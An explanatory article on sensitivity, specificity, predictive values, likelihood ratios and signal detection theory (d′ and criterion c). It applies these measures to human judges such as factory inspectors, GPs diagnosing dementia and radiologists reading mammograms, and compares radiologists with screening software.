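# Sensitivity, specificity and signal detection measures applied to human judgement

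## The four outcomes of a yes-or-no judgement and the rates drawn from them

Sensitivity and specificity are two rates that describe how often a yes-or-no judgement is right. Sensitivity is the share of cases with a condition to which the judge says yes, and specificity is the share of cases without the condition to which the judge says no. Doctors mostly see these rates in descriptions of laboratory tests, but they can also be calculated for people, such as a radiologist looking for a tumour or a witness looking for a face, as long as the right answers are known. Since the early 1950s, psychologists have been able to explain the rates using signal detection theory, an account of how people decide when the evidence is noisy.

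The arithmetic behind these rates is short and undisputed, though many professionals get it wrong. People disagree about what one can conclude about a person from the rates.

### The two-by-two table

Take an invented factory inspector who looks at 1,000 items, of which 100 are faulty. The inspector catches 80 of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 sound ones. Every judgement falls into one of four cells:

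| | Inspector says "faulty" | Inspector says "sound" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item is faulty | 80 hits | 20 misses | 100 |
| Item is sound | 90 false alarms | 810 correct rejections | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Medical writers call the same four outcomes true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. *The accuracy of yes/no classification*, a set of lecture notes from the University of Pennsylvania, applies the table beyond factories and clinics, to questions such as whether two photographs show the same person and whether a witness is telling the truth. Each use requires a reference standard, the procedure whose answer is treated as correct. For the inspector, it might be a laboratory that cuts every item open.

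Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from one row. The inspector's sensitivity, also called the hit rate, is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is 810 out of 900, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the remaining 90 out of 900, so it always equals one minus specificity. Listing the miss rate as well would add nothing, since it is one minus sensitivity. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the four rates from a memory test with the same layout contain only two pieces of information, one for each row.

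The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of all items that are faulty, here 10%. It does not depend on the inspector's judgements.

Each column gives a predictive value. Of the 170 items that the inspector flagged, 80 are faulty, so the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are right, is 47%. The negative predictive value, the share of "sound" verdicts that are right, is 810 out of 830, or about 98%. People mix up sensitivity and positive predictive value, probably because both fractions have the same 80 hits on top. Sensitivity divides those hits by the number of faulty items, while positive predictive value divides them by the number of flagged items.

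### What the base rate does to a yes

Suppose the factory improves and the next batch of 1,000 contains only 10 faulty items. The inspector's two rates stay the same.

| | 100 faulty items | 10 faulty items |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80 | 8 |
| Misses | 20 | 2 |
| False alarms | 90 | 99 |
| Correct rejections | 810 | 891 |
| Flags that are right | 47% | 7.5% |
| All answers that are right | 89% | 89.9% |
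| Right answers from someone who always says "sound" | 90% | 99% |

More than nine flags in ten are now wrong, and the inspector hasn't got any worse. There are simply more sound items to be wrong about and fewer faulty ones to find. Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give the general formula:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

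For the second batch, that is 0.008 divided by 0.107. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the base rate changes. Monaghan and colleagues treat this assumption as safe for practical purposes, but note that the two rates can sometimes change with the base rate. This exception matters much more when the judge is a person.

Percent correct, in the bottom line of the table, can be misleading. Someone who always said "sound" without looking would get 99% of the second batch right and would beat the inspector on both batches. Percent correct is an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by the base rate, so when faults are rare it depends almost entirely on specificity, which anyone can make perfect by never saying yes.

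In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley began issuing twice-daily tornado forecasts for eighteen regions of the United States. CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a worked example from an Australian weather research centre, lists 28 hits, 23 misses, 72 false alarms and 2,680 correct rejections. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but a critic pointed out that always forecasting "no tornado" would have been right 98.2% of the time.

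Finley's forecasts were informative, even though most of the yeses were wrong. Finley foresaw 28 of the 51 tornadoes, a sensitivity of 55%, and raised a false alarm on only 2.6% of the occasions without one. The chance of a tornado in any given forecast period was 1.8%, but when Finley forecast one, it was 28%. The names of these measures are easy to confuse. Meteorologists use "false alarm ratio" for the share of yes forecasts that turn out wrong, which for Finley is 72%. The false-alarm rate as defined above is 2.6%, because it divides the same 72 false alarms by the number of occasions without a tornado instead of the number of yes forecasts.

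Whether an inspector is worth employing also depends on the cost of each kind of error. According to the University of Pennsylvania notes, no overall verdict on a method makes sense without those figures. In the first batch, using the inspector rather than passing everything catches 80 more faults but flags 90 sound items, which is worthwhile if a missed fault costs more than about 1.1 times as much as a false alarm. In the second batch, the inspector catches 8 faults and raises 99 false alarms, so a missed fault has to cost more than about 12 times as much.

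### How far to believe the inspector

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly an answer such as "faulty" counts as evidence, and it does not depend on the proportion of faulty items in the batch. Deeks and Altman (2004), in *Diagnostic tests 4*, define it as the probability of a particular result in people who have the disease, divided by its probability in people who do not. The inspector says "faulty" for 80% of faulty items and 10% of sound ones, so the ratio for "faulty" is 8. For "sound" it is 20% divided by 90%, or about 0.22. A ratio of 1 would mean that the answer was no evidence either way.

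The listener converts the starting probability to odds, multiplies them by the ratio, and converts the result back to a probability. In the first batch, a random item has a 10% chance of being faulty, or odds of 1 to 9. Hearing "faulty" multiplies those odds by 8, giving 8 to 9, which is 8 chances in 17, or 47% as before. Hearing "sound" multiplies them by 0.22, leaving a chance of about 2.4%, which matches the 20 faulty items among the 830 that the inspector passed. In the second batch, the odds start at 1 to 99, and a flag raises them to 8 to 99, or 7.5%. A listener who had other reasons to put the chance at 50% should raise it to 89% on hearing "faulty" and lower it to 18% on hearing "sound".

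Deeks and Altman give ratios above 10 or below 0.1 as the usual mark of strong evidence, and the inspector's ratios reach neither threshold. Deeks and Altman's example is smoking history as a sign of obstructive airway disease. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of the disease, the same starting point as an item in the first batch. Having smoked the equivalent of a pack a day for more than 40 years has a ratio of about 20, so it raises that chance to about 69%. Having smoked that much for 20 to 40 years has a ratio of almost exactly 1, so it hardly changes the estimate. Sorting everyone into "smoker" and "non-smoker" would have hidden the difference between these groups. Human judgements can lose information in the same way. An inspector's "certainly faulty" and "possibly faulty" have different ratios, but a form with a single box for "faulty" doesn't record which one the inspector meant.

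Ratios also make it easy to account for a second opinion. If another inspector with the same rates also says "faulty", the listener multiplies the odds by 8 again, and the probability that an item from the first batch is faulty rises from 47% to 88%. This calculation assumes that the second inspector's mistakes are independent of the first's. If both inspectors mistake the same harmless scratch for a crack, the second "faulty" adds very little information.

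A common mistake is to confuse sensitivity with predictive value, and so to believe that because the inspector catches 80% of faults, a flagged item is 80% likely to be faulty. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, calls this the confusion of the inverse and compares it to reasoning that because dogs usually have four legs, a four-legged animal is probably a dog. Another common mistake is to ignore the base rate. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* treats the two errors as intertwined and cites a study by Gigerenzer and colleagues in which 79% of 160 gynaecologists gave a wrong answer to a problem of this kind about breast cancer screening.

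Doctors' own estimates can show how heavily they weigh a test result. If a doctor estimates a patient's chance of disease before and after a test, dividing the later odds by the earlier ones gives the likelihood ratio the doctor implicitly used. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* reports such ratios. The median doctor greatly overreacted to a positive exercise stress test, which checks for poor blood supply to the heart, with an implied ratio of 21 when the evidence supports 2.0 to 2.7. For a positive mammogram, the median ratio was 44, against an evidence range of 13 to 33. For urine cultures, it was 9, which matched the evidence.

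The tables above use whole numbers of items rather than percentages because people solve these problems much more often when the numbers are counts such as "10 out of 100", which psychologists call natural frequencies (*Explaining success in Bayesian reasoning with the adaptive toolbox and expertise*). Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, call such counts the gold standard for understanding a single test result but suspect that they may work less well for several results in a row, where odds and ratios are especially useful.

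### Why one rate alone is no evidence of ability

A colleague of the inspector who flagged 80% of the items at random, without looking at them, would catch 80 of the 100 faulty items, giving the same 80% sensitivity as the inspector. But the colleague would also flag 720 of the 900 sound items, which is also 80%. The likelihood ratio would be 80% divided by 80%, or 1, so a flagged item would be as likely to be faulty as any other.

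A person with no ability to tell the two kinds of item apart can reach any sensitivity by saying yes often enough, and any specificity by saying no often enough. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of a person who studies 25 faces, sees the same 25 again, and says "yes, I saw that one" to every face. The person scores 100%, but could have an excellent memory or be an amnesic who says yes to everything. The test would have to mix new faces with the old to distinguish the two. According to the encyclopedia, researchers still publish accuracy scores from tests with only one kind of item surprisingly often.

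Some real medical tests also combine high sensitivity with low specificity. Trevethan lists one for shoulder pain with a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 7%. Because 93% of the people without the condition also test positive, the likelihood ratio of a positive result is only 1.03. Monaghan and colleagues work through a more useful example, a blood measure for prostate cancer adjusted for the size of the gland, with a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 16%. Among the 2,162 men in that sample, 23% had significant cancer. The figure was 26% among those who tested positive and 4% among those who tested negative. A negative result was therefore useful even though a positive one was nearly useless, which one could not tell from either rate alone.

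The same is true of real inspectors. In Judi See's study for Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, 82 inspectors examined 140 parts of the kind used in nuclear weapons. They flagged 85% of the defective parts, a little above the industry average of 80%, and 35% of the good ones. The likelihood ratio for a flag was therefore about 2.4, compared with 8 for the invented inspector, whose sensitivity is lower. If these inspectors checked the first batch, only 21% of their flags would be right. Their "sound" verdicts, with a likelihood ratio of 0.23, are about as good as the invented inspector's.

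So many false alarms are unusual in inspection work. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, reports that most complex inspection tasks have error rates of 20% to 30%, and that misses are much more common than false alarms.

### Other meanings of "sensitivity"

Psychologists often use "sensitivity" to mean d′ ("d-prime") rather than the hit rate. d′ is an estimate of how far apart the two kinds of case lie on the judge's inner scale of evidence. If an inspector becomes more reluctant to flag anything, the hit rate falls, but d′ may not change. People who work on pattern recognition avoid the ambiguity by calling the hit rate "recall" and the positive predictive value "precision".

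In philosophy, "sensitivity" is a term from the theory of knowledge. Becker and Black's *The resilience of sensitivity* states it as a condition on knowing: a person knows that something is true only if they would not believe it if it were false. The inspector knows that an item is faulty only if the inspector would not have thought it faulty if it had been sound. Philosophers mostly associate the idea with Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981).

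Roush (2012), in *Sensitivity and Closure*, restates Nozick's sensitivity condition as a high probability that a person does not believe a claim, given that it is false. Statisticians would call this high specificity. Their term "sensitivity" corresponds to Nozick's companion condition, "adherence", which in probability terms is a high chance of believing the claim given that it is true. Nozick used "sensitivity" for the two conditions together. The word later came to mean only the first, although the second is the one that matches statistical usage.

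From here on, "sensitivity" means the hit rate and nothing else, and d′ goes by the name of discriminability.

Some people treat a clinician as a kind of diagnostic test and use sensitivity and specificity to describe the clinician just as they would a blood test. Signal detection theorists reply that both rates combine how well a person can tell the cases apart with how readily that person says yes, and they replace the rates with separate measures of these two things. Others hold that any such figure describes a person in a particular setting, not the person alone, so the same judge may have different figures if the mix of cases or the base rate changes.

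## The first view: a clinician can be scored like a diagnostic test

Judging by touch whether someone has a fever can be scored like a diagnostic test. The calculation needs only the person's yes-or-no answers and thermometer readings as the reference standard, without any record of what the person felt. Feinstein's 1975 paper, *On the sensitivity, specificity, and discrimination of diagnostic tests*, gives data on 1,149 temperatures estimated by touch. The estimates detected 80 of the 138 fevers of 38°C or more, which gives a sensitivity of 58%. They wrongly indicated a fever in 18 of the other 1,011 cases, which gives a specificity of 98%.

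People who hold the first view score doctors in the same way. They treat a doctor's opinion as an index test, researchers' term for the test they are checking. A specialist's later diagnosis can take the place of the thermometer.

Sensitivity and specificity can be calculated without knowing how the doctor reached an opinion, which is useful because doctors often can't explain it. In *Understanding the role of GPs' gut feelings in diagnosing cancer*, Friedemann Smith, Drew and colleagues (2020) reviewed interviews in which general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) described a suspicion of cancer as a lurch in the stomach or a prickling at the back of the neck. Some GPs left such feelings out of their referral letters, and others had seen specialists reject referrals based on them. Measuring the sensitivity and specificity of these feelings would give specialists firmer evidence than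 the GP's word.

The two rates can also be used to compare a person directly with a blood test or a questionnaire. Feinstein thought the rates had become so popular because, unlike predictive values, they don't change with the base rate. But he warned that they still depend on the kinds of patients in each group.

### Yerushalmy's X-ray readers

The idea of scoring a doctor's examination in the same way as a laboratory test is at least a century old. *The Law of Chance as Applied to Diagnostic Tests* (1914) uses the example of a test that is positive in 90% of people with a disease and 10% of people without it. According to this short journal note, the argument is the same whether the test is a physical examination or a reaction in blood serum.

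The ideas of sensitivity and specificity go back to blood tests for syphilis in the early 1900s. Feinstein credits the statistician Jacob Yerushalmy with introducing the terms in 1947, during research on how radiologists differ. Yerushalmy's paper, *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis* (1947), only partly supports this account. Yerushalmy wanted to know which of four kinds of chest X-ray was best for finding tuberculosis, so the two rates were meant to describe the films rather than the radiologists. He also called calculating them "the usual procedure".

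The readers, meaning the people who interpreted the images, were inconsistent, which made it hard to compare the types of film. Five experts independently read films of about 1,200 residents of a Veterans' Administration institution. On the standard large film, one reader found only about half as many positive cases as another. Reader N read the standard films twice, some months apart, and the first time missed 22% of the cases that N called positive the second time. On the other three kinds of film, N missed 24% to 30%. Without the repeat reading of the standard films, those misses would have seemed to be the fault of the films, when they were mostly due to N's inconsistency.

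To average out differences between readers, Yerushalmy pooled their readings. Each person had 20 readings, one from each of five readers on each of four kinds of film, and Yerushalmy counted the person as positive if at least 11 were positive. This gave 62 positive people and, with five readers, a possible 310 positive readings for each kind of film. The readers made 250 of these on the standard film and 259 on each of the others, so no kind of film was clearly better for finding cases.

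The statistician J. Neyman came closer to scoring a person. In a discussion published with Yerushalmy's paper and the editorial *Evaluating Roentgenographic Techniques* (1947), he assumed that the five readers were equally good and never missed severe disease. On those assumptions, each reader would flag about 54 of every 100 films showing moderate disease and pass about 99 of every 100 clear ones. He concluded that a positive reading was a definite warning, but that a single negative reading meant little and patients needed several.

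The study that made the two terms famous involved human readers, but Yerushalmy treated their disagreements as a nuisance to remove. In the studies that follow, researchers set out to measure the person.

### Family doctors and dementia

*Clinical judgment of GPs for the diagnosis of dementia* (Creavin, Haworth and colleagues, 2021) follows the first view very closely. GPs at 21 practices around Bristol, England, referred patients aged over 70 who had symptoms such as memory loss but no diagnosis. The referral form asked for the GP's "gut feeling" and offered three answers: normal, impaired but without dementia, or dementia. A specialist who didn't know the GP's answer then examined each patient for about an hour, and a second specialist settled the borderline cases. The specialists' diagnosis was the reference standard.

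Of the 240 patients, 132 had dementia. The GPs had said "dementia" for 74 of them, a sensitivity of 56%, and had not said it for 96 of the 108 others, a specificity of 89%. The likelihood ratio was 5.1 for a "dementia" answer and 0.49 for any other answer. A GP's suspicion is therefore good evidence of dementia, but the lack of it does little to rule dementia out.

These rates pool the judgements of many GPs. Creavin and colleagues estimate that the practices had the equivalent of 142 full-time GPs, and the 56% could be an average of very different individual rates. Other studies of GPs and dementia have found sensitivities from 42% to 100% and specificities from 58% to 100%, although most of them included patients without symptoms.

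Two years later, *A diagnostic test accuracy study investigating GP clinical impression* (Creavin, Fish and colleagues, 2023) compared the GPs' judgements with the results of several brief tests given to the same patients. The table shows a selection of the results, with likelihood ratios calculated from the published rates.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Likelihood ratio of a no |
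|---|---|---|---|---|
| GP's judgement | 56% | 89% | 5.1 | 0.49 |
| Phototest | 57% | 82% | 3.2 | 0.52 |
| Scenery Picture Memory Test | 77% | 78% | 3.5 | 0.29 |
| Six-item Cognitive Impairment Test | 76% | 70% | 2.5 | 0.34 |
| GP Assessment of Cognition (GPCOG) | 93% | 52% | 1.9 | 0.13 |
| Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) | 100% | 16% | 1.2 | 0 |

The GPs matched the Phototest on sensitivity and did somewhat better on specificity, without giving any test. The MoCA typically took 11 minutes and identified everyone with dementia, but it flagged 84% of the people without dementia. British policy at the time encouraged GPs to use the MoCA. The study had only 240 patients, so the margins of error are wide and the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

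Knowing the sensitivity and specificity of a GP's judgement also makes it possible to estimate how well it would work in sequence with other tests. If 1,000 patients like these took the Scenery Picture Memory Test, the best single test in the battery, about 225 would get a wrong result. If the GP's judgement instead decided which of two other tests each patient took, about 213 would. Creavin and colleagues say that gains of this kind could still be due to chance.

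### Gut feelings about serious illness

A vague sense that something is wrong is harder to score than an opinion about whether a patient has dementia, but researchers have tried. Oliva-Fanlo, March and colleagues (2022), in *Prospective Observational Study on the Prevalence and Diagnostic Value*, asked 155 Spanish GPs to fill in a short questionnaire after seeing each of 1,487 patients with a new complaint. According to their answers, the GPs felt alarm in 22% of consultations and reassurance in 75%. The reference standard was the patient's medical record, which the researchers searched for new diagnoses of cancer or other serious disease.

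After two months, alarm had a sensitivity of 59% and a specificity of 79%. Only 12% of the patients who had alarmed their GP had received a serious diagnosis, against about 2.5% of those who had reassured them. After six months, the specificity was 80%, but the sensitivity had dropped to 49%. The GPs' feelings were the same in both calculations, but more diagnoses had been recorded by six months, many of them in patients who had not alarmed their GP.

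Only nine of the 116 serious diagnoses at six months were cancers, although journalists and doctors often discuss such results as evidence about cancer. The feeling also affected which diagnoses were recorded. GPs ordered laboratory tests for 62% of the patients who alarmed them and 41% of the rest, so they had a better chance of finding disease where they already suspected it. This probably makes the sensitivity look higher than it was.

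Friedemann Smith and colleagues combined four studies on cancer. The odds of a cancer diagnosis were 4.2 times as high when a GP had recorded a gut feeling as when the GP had not. The review doesn't give a combined sensitivity or specificity, but its table of counts lets readers calculate both for each study.

| Who took part | Sensitivity | Specificity | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPs in Denmark | 27% | 94% | 6.2 |
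| GPs in Norway | 71% | 72% | 6.4 |
| GPs in six European countries | 50% | 83% | 4.9 |
| Danish patients already referred for possible cancer | 33% | 79% | 1.9 |

The Danish and Norwegian GPs in the top two rows did about equally well by odds ratio, but the Norwegians had much higher sensitivity (71% against 27%) and the Danes had much higher specificity. The Norwegian GPs had recorded a suspicion for 28% of the patients counted and the Danish GPs for 6%. The studies also differed in their patients and in what they counted as a gut feeling, so it would be rash to conclude from the sensitivities that Norwegian GPs are better at sensing cancer.

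### How far readers differ

A cleaner comparison gives every clinician the same cases. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* (2008), Molins, Macià and colleagues had 28 Spanish radiologists read the same 200 mammograms. Thirty came from women with cancer confirmed by laboratory examination of tissue, and 170 from women who were still free of cancer two years later. Average sensitivity was 84%, with individual radiologists ranging from 63% to 97%. Average specificity was 64%, with a range of 34% to 85%.

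Some of that spread is luck, because with only 30 cancers, each one changes sensitivity by more than three percentage points. The set was also harder than ordinary screening, because it included many healthy women whom the screening programme had recalled by mistake. But specificity was measured on 170 women, and it still varied widely. One radiologist would have called back about two-thirds of the healthy women and another about one in seven.

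If a radiologist is like a diagnostic test, then these 28 are 28 different tests, and a patient would want to know which one she was getting. The first view is compatible with these differences, which can be informative. The seven radiologists who didn't routinely read mammograms had the same average sensitivity as the other 21 but a specificity of 56% instead of 66%, so routine practice seems to go with fewer false alarms.

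Molins and colleagues also noticed that the radiologists with higher sensitivity often had more false alarms. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) found a similar pattern in a much larger study of real screening, which followed 106,093 examinations read by eight radiologists in the southern Netherlands. Cancers that were found over the next two years counted as misses. The radiologists' sensitivity averaged 63.9%, ranging from 51.5% to 75.0%, and their specificity averaged 99.2%. They referred between 0.9% and 1.5% of women for further tests, and those who referred more women tended to have higher sensitivity (a correlation of 0.75, where 1 would be a perfect match). Experience was almost unrelated to how often they referred.

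Some correlation was bound to appear, because each extra cancer a radiologist finds is also an extra referral. But the radiologist who referred most referred about 6 more women per 1,000 than the one who referred least, while the number of cancers found differed between radiologists by at most 1.6 per 1,000, so most of the extra referrals must have been women without cancer.

This is a problem for the first view because the radiologist with a sensitivity of 75.0% may be better at seeing cancer, or may just call women back on weaker evidence. The second possibility should show up as lower specificity, but in screening the drop is easy to overlook. A fall from 99.4% to 99.0% looks small, but it means 4 more of every 1,000 healthy women get a worrying letter.

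The Bristol GPs' form, for example, had three answers, and Creavin and colleagues counted only "dementia" as a yes. If we also count "impaired but without dementia" as a yes, leaving every GP's answer unchanged, the GPs catch 126 of the 132 people with dementia but correctly pass only 28 of the 108 others. Their sensitivity rises from 56% to 95% and their specificity falls from 89% to 26%, which puts them close to the MoCA.

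McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) had already distinguished tests that can only come out positive or negative, which have a fixed sensitivity and specificity, from tests with graded results, where both rates depend on the cutoff someone chooses. A clinician's rates look fixed because the clinician answers yes or no, but they also depend on a cutoff because the impressions behind those answers are graded. In signal detection theory, this cutoff is called the criterion, and it explains the whole trade-off between sensitivity and specificity.

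A defender of the first view can reasonably reply that diagnostic tests have cutoffs too. The MoCA's rates of 100% and 16% hold for a threshold of 26 points. Another threshold would give different rates, but the MoCA still has a sensitivity. Researchers report both rates and state the threshold. Similarly, a radiologist has a usual cutoff, and her two rates describe how she performs with it. Those rates may be all that matters to a hospital that wants to know how many cancers she will miss next year.

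The reply is reasonable but incomplete. A clinic can print a test's cutoff of 26 on a form, but no one can write down how suspicious a shadow has to look before a particular radiologist refers the patient. That makes it hard to check whether she is still using the same standard a year later.

Reporting both rates doesn't always show who is better, either. Among the 21 routine readers in the Spanish study, those under 45 had a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 58%. For those over 45, the figures were 81% and 68%. Youden's index, a common way to combine the two rates, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. It was 0.48 for the younger group and 0.49 for the older. When Molins and colleagues adjusted for other differences and gave cancers and healthy women equal weight, they found no difference in accuracy by age. The older radiologists apparently missed more cancers but raised fewer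 false alarms, with about the same overall proportion of mistakes. Feinstein complained that Youden's index hides such differences, because a single number can't show which of the two rates is the good one.

### Human rates as the yardstick for software

Software that reads mammograms gives each examination a score, and a researcher can set the cutoff for a positive result anywhere. If a human reader has a specificity of 90%, the researcher adjusts the program's cutoff until it also classifies 90% of healthy women as negative, then compares the two sensitivities. This avoids the problem of the eager referrer, because the program can't achieve a higher sensitivity just by raising more false alarms.

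Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, found nine studies, covering 5,550 cancers, with enough detail to reconstruct the two-by-two table. Three matched the program's specificity to a human reader's. Four used a cutoff that the vendor recommended or that was built into the program. The other two chose the cutoff with the best Youden's index on the same data they used for the evaluation, which inflates both sensitivity and specificity. Overall, the programs had a sensitivity of 73.3% at a specificity of 92.4%. Ciurescu and colleagues consider that broadly comparable to a single human reader, but warn that the average is hard to interpret because the studies set their cutoffs by different rules.

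Matching a program's specificity to a radiologist's makes the program as lenient or as strict as that radiologist. If researchers had matched a program to the most lenient of the 28 Spanish radiologists, it would have flagged 66% of the healthy women. If they had matched it to the strictest, it would have flagged 15%. The same program would have had a much higher sensitivity in the first case. Readers therefore need to know which radiologist was used in order to interpret a claim that software "detects more cancers than a radiologist at the same specificity".

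Comparing people and programs over all possible cutoffs avoids this, but the human performance used as a benchmark still varies between studies. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation of cancers from healthy breasts. Ciurescu and colleagues list an area for the software in 14 studies, but only three of these also give one for radiologists. The software scored higher in two of the three, by 0.84 to 0.81 and by 0.80 to 0.74, and much lower in the third, by 0.83 to 0.93. Although the programs and the women differed from study to study, the software's scores varied by only 0.04, while the radiologists' varied by 0.19.

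## The second view: signal detection theory separates discriminability from bias

People who hold the second view use signal detection theory to tell whether a radiologist with a high sensitivity is good at seeing cancer or just quick to refer. They use d′ to measure how well she distinguishes cases with cancer from cases without it, and c to measure how much evidence she needs before she says yes.

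### Noisy evidence and a movable criterion

In *Signal Detection Theory*, Landy uses the example of someone looking down a foggy street at night who hears a sound like footsteps, smells faint perfume and sees an outline that might be a person. The theory assumes that the brain combines these clues into a single number, the strength of the evidence that somebody is there. The number tends to be higher when the street is occupied, but it varies, partly because the fog shifts and partly because nerve cells respond a little differently each time to the same sight, so an empty street will sometimes produce stronger evidence than an occupied one.

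If someone recorded this number on thousands of nights, the values from empty nights would form a bell curve, and those from occupied nights would form another further up the scale. In the simplest version of the theory, the two curves have the same width. Where they overlap, the same evidence can come from either kind of night, so no way of answering can be right every time. The observer has to choose a criterion, the amount of evidence needed for a yes, and accept the mistakes that come with it.

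Sensitivity (H) is the share of the "occupied" curve that lies above the criterion, and the false-alarm rate (F) is the share of the "empty" curve that lies above it. Lowering the criterion increases both shares and raising it reduces both, so sensitivity and specificity trade off. The observer can gain sensitivity without extra false alarms only if the curves move further apart, for example because the fog lifts.

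### Calculating d′ and c

The two curves can't be observed directly, but H and F are enough to calculate the distance between the curves and the position of the criterion. Both are measured in standard deviations, and the standard deviation describes how wide a curve is. The function z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, so that a proportion p of the area under the curve lies below z(p). Half of the area lies below the middle, so z(0.50) is 0. z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1.

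Put zero at the middle of the curve for cases without the condition. The middle of the curve for cases with the condition is then at d′. Call the position of the criterion k. If k is 1, about 16% of the lower curve lies above it, and z(0.16) is −1. In general, z(F) = −k. The criterion is d′ − k below the middle of the upper curve, so z(H) = d′ − k. Subtracting z(F) from z(H) removes k and leaves the distance between the curves:

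d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The point halfway between the curves is at d′/2, and c is the distance from there to the criterion, or k − d′/2. Since z(H) + z(F) = d′ − 2k,

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A judge with a positive c is reluctant to say yes, and one with a negative c says yes readily. When c is zero, the share of real cases the judge misses equals the share of other cases the judge wrongly flags.

Landy works an example in which an observer says yes on 47 of 60 trials with a signal and 21 of 60 without one. Here z(H) is 0.78 and z(F) is −0.39, so d′ is 1.17 and c is −0.20. Landy gives the criterion as 0.39 because that value is measured from the middle of the no-signal curve. Published criterion values are therefore comparable only if researchers measured them from the same point.

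The formulas don't give finite values when a judge makes no misses or no false alarms, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. A common remedy is to add half a trial to each of the four cells of the table. In Landy's example, where the remedy isn't needed, it changes d′ only from 1.17 to 1.15.

### Two people with equally good memories

Suppose two people study some faces, then see equal numbers of studied and new faces and say whether they have seen each one before.

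| | Participant A | Participant B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 84% | 98% |
| False-alarm rate | 16% | 50% |
| Percent correct | 84% | 74% |
| Youden's index | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| d′ | 1.99 | 2.05 |
| c | 0.00 | −1.03 |

Participant B recognises more of the old faces, but A gets more answers right. According to signal detection theory, their memories are about equally good, with a d′ of about 2 for both. B just needs a much weaker feeling of familiarity to say "old". If B moved the criterion up to the halfway point, B would get about 85% of both the old and the new faces right, and the difference in percent correct would almost disappear.

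The same calculation helps with some of the judges in the previous sections.

| | Sensitivity | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The invented factory inspector | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Finley's tornado forecasts | 55% | 2.6% | 2.06 | 0.91 |
| Inspectors of nuclear weapon parts | 85% | 35% | 1.42 | −0.33 |
| Spanish radiologists under 45 | 90% | 42% | 1.48 | −0.54 |
| Spanish radiologists over 45 | 81% | 32% | 1.35 | −0.21 |

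Finley distinguished tornado days from other days about as well as the inspector distinguishes faulty items from sound ones, but he caught a much smaller share, mainly because he needed more evidence before saying yes. The two groups of Spanish radiologists also differ more in c than in d′, which fits the earlier finding that they were about equally accurate overall.

The last three rows are only approximate because they use average rates for groups. If people have the same d′ but use different criteria, calculating d′ from their average rates underestimates it.

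### From Fechner's weights to radar

The idea of noisy evidence comes from Gustav Fechner, the German scientist who founded the experimental study of sensation. In 1860 he proposed that how heavy a weight feels varies from one lift to the next, so someone comparing 18 grams with 20 will sometimes feel that the lighter weight is heavier. He treated these mistakes like measurement errors in physics, which follow a bell curve, so he could use their frequency to calculate how far apart the two feelings were. According to *Rediscovering the Past*, this was the first theory of mental judgement to use bell-shaped error, but it was later forgotten.

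In 1927, the American psychologist Louis Thurstone extended the idea to qualities that no instrument can measure, such as how much people like two brands. Swets (1986), in *Indices of Discrimination or Diagnostic Accuracy*, traces the theory's two overlapping curves to what Thurstone called "discriminal dispersions". But people who compare two things only have to choose the one that feels heavier or better, so they don't need the kind of criterion required to decide whether a single faint blip is an aircraft.

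Military engineers faced decisions of this second kind. *Statistical Decision Theory* gives the wartime example of deciding whether to attack a possible submarine. In *The theory of signal detectability*, Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954) at the University of Michigan studied how an observer should decide whether a changing voltage was noise alone or a signal mixed with noise, and what kind of receiver would decide best. Engineers at MIT worked on the same problem at about the same time.

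Acoustics Today (2021) credits the Michigan researcher Wilson "Spike" Tanner with applying this mathematics to people. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, analysed how people detect a light against a uniformly lit background. In two experiments the same year, reported in *The human use of information*, they found that observers tended towards the behaviour that would earn them the most on average. This suggested that people adjust their criterion to suit the rewards.

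### What a fixed threshold could not explain

Many psychologists had instead assumed that the senses have a fixed threshold. In the strictest version of this idea, a faint light either crosses the threshold, so that the person sees it, or has no effect at all. Noise alone never crosses it. Every false alarm must then be a guess. If a signal crosses the threshold on a proportion p of trials, and the person guesses on the rest, the National Academies give the relation between the two rates as

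H = p + (1 − p) × F

This makes different predictions from signal detection theory. For participant A, with rates of 84% and 16%, p would be 0.81, meaning that A would truly recognise 81% of the old faces and guess about the others. The table shows what should happen if A became more or less willing to say "old".

| A's false-alarm rate | Sensitivity with a fixed threshold | Sensitivity in signal detection theory |
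|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 98% |
| 16% | 84% | 84% |
| 1% | 81% | 37% |

If there were a fixed threshold, A could get rid of almost all false alarms by guessing less, and would lose very few hits. In signal detection theory, A would lose more than half of the hits, because some new faces feel as familiar as many of the old ones. On a graph of sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, the threshold account gives a straight line and signal detection theory gives a bowed curve. According to the National Academies, detection experiments give bowed curves. People can also report many degrees of confidence, which would be strange if they had only two internal states, "seen" and "not seen".

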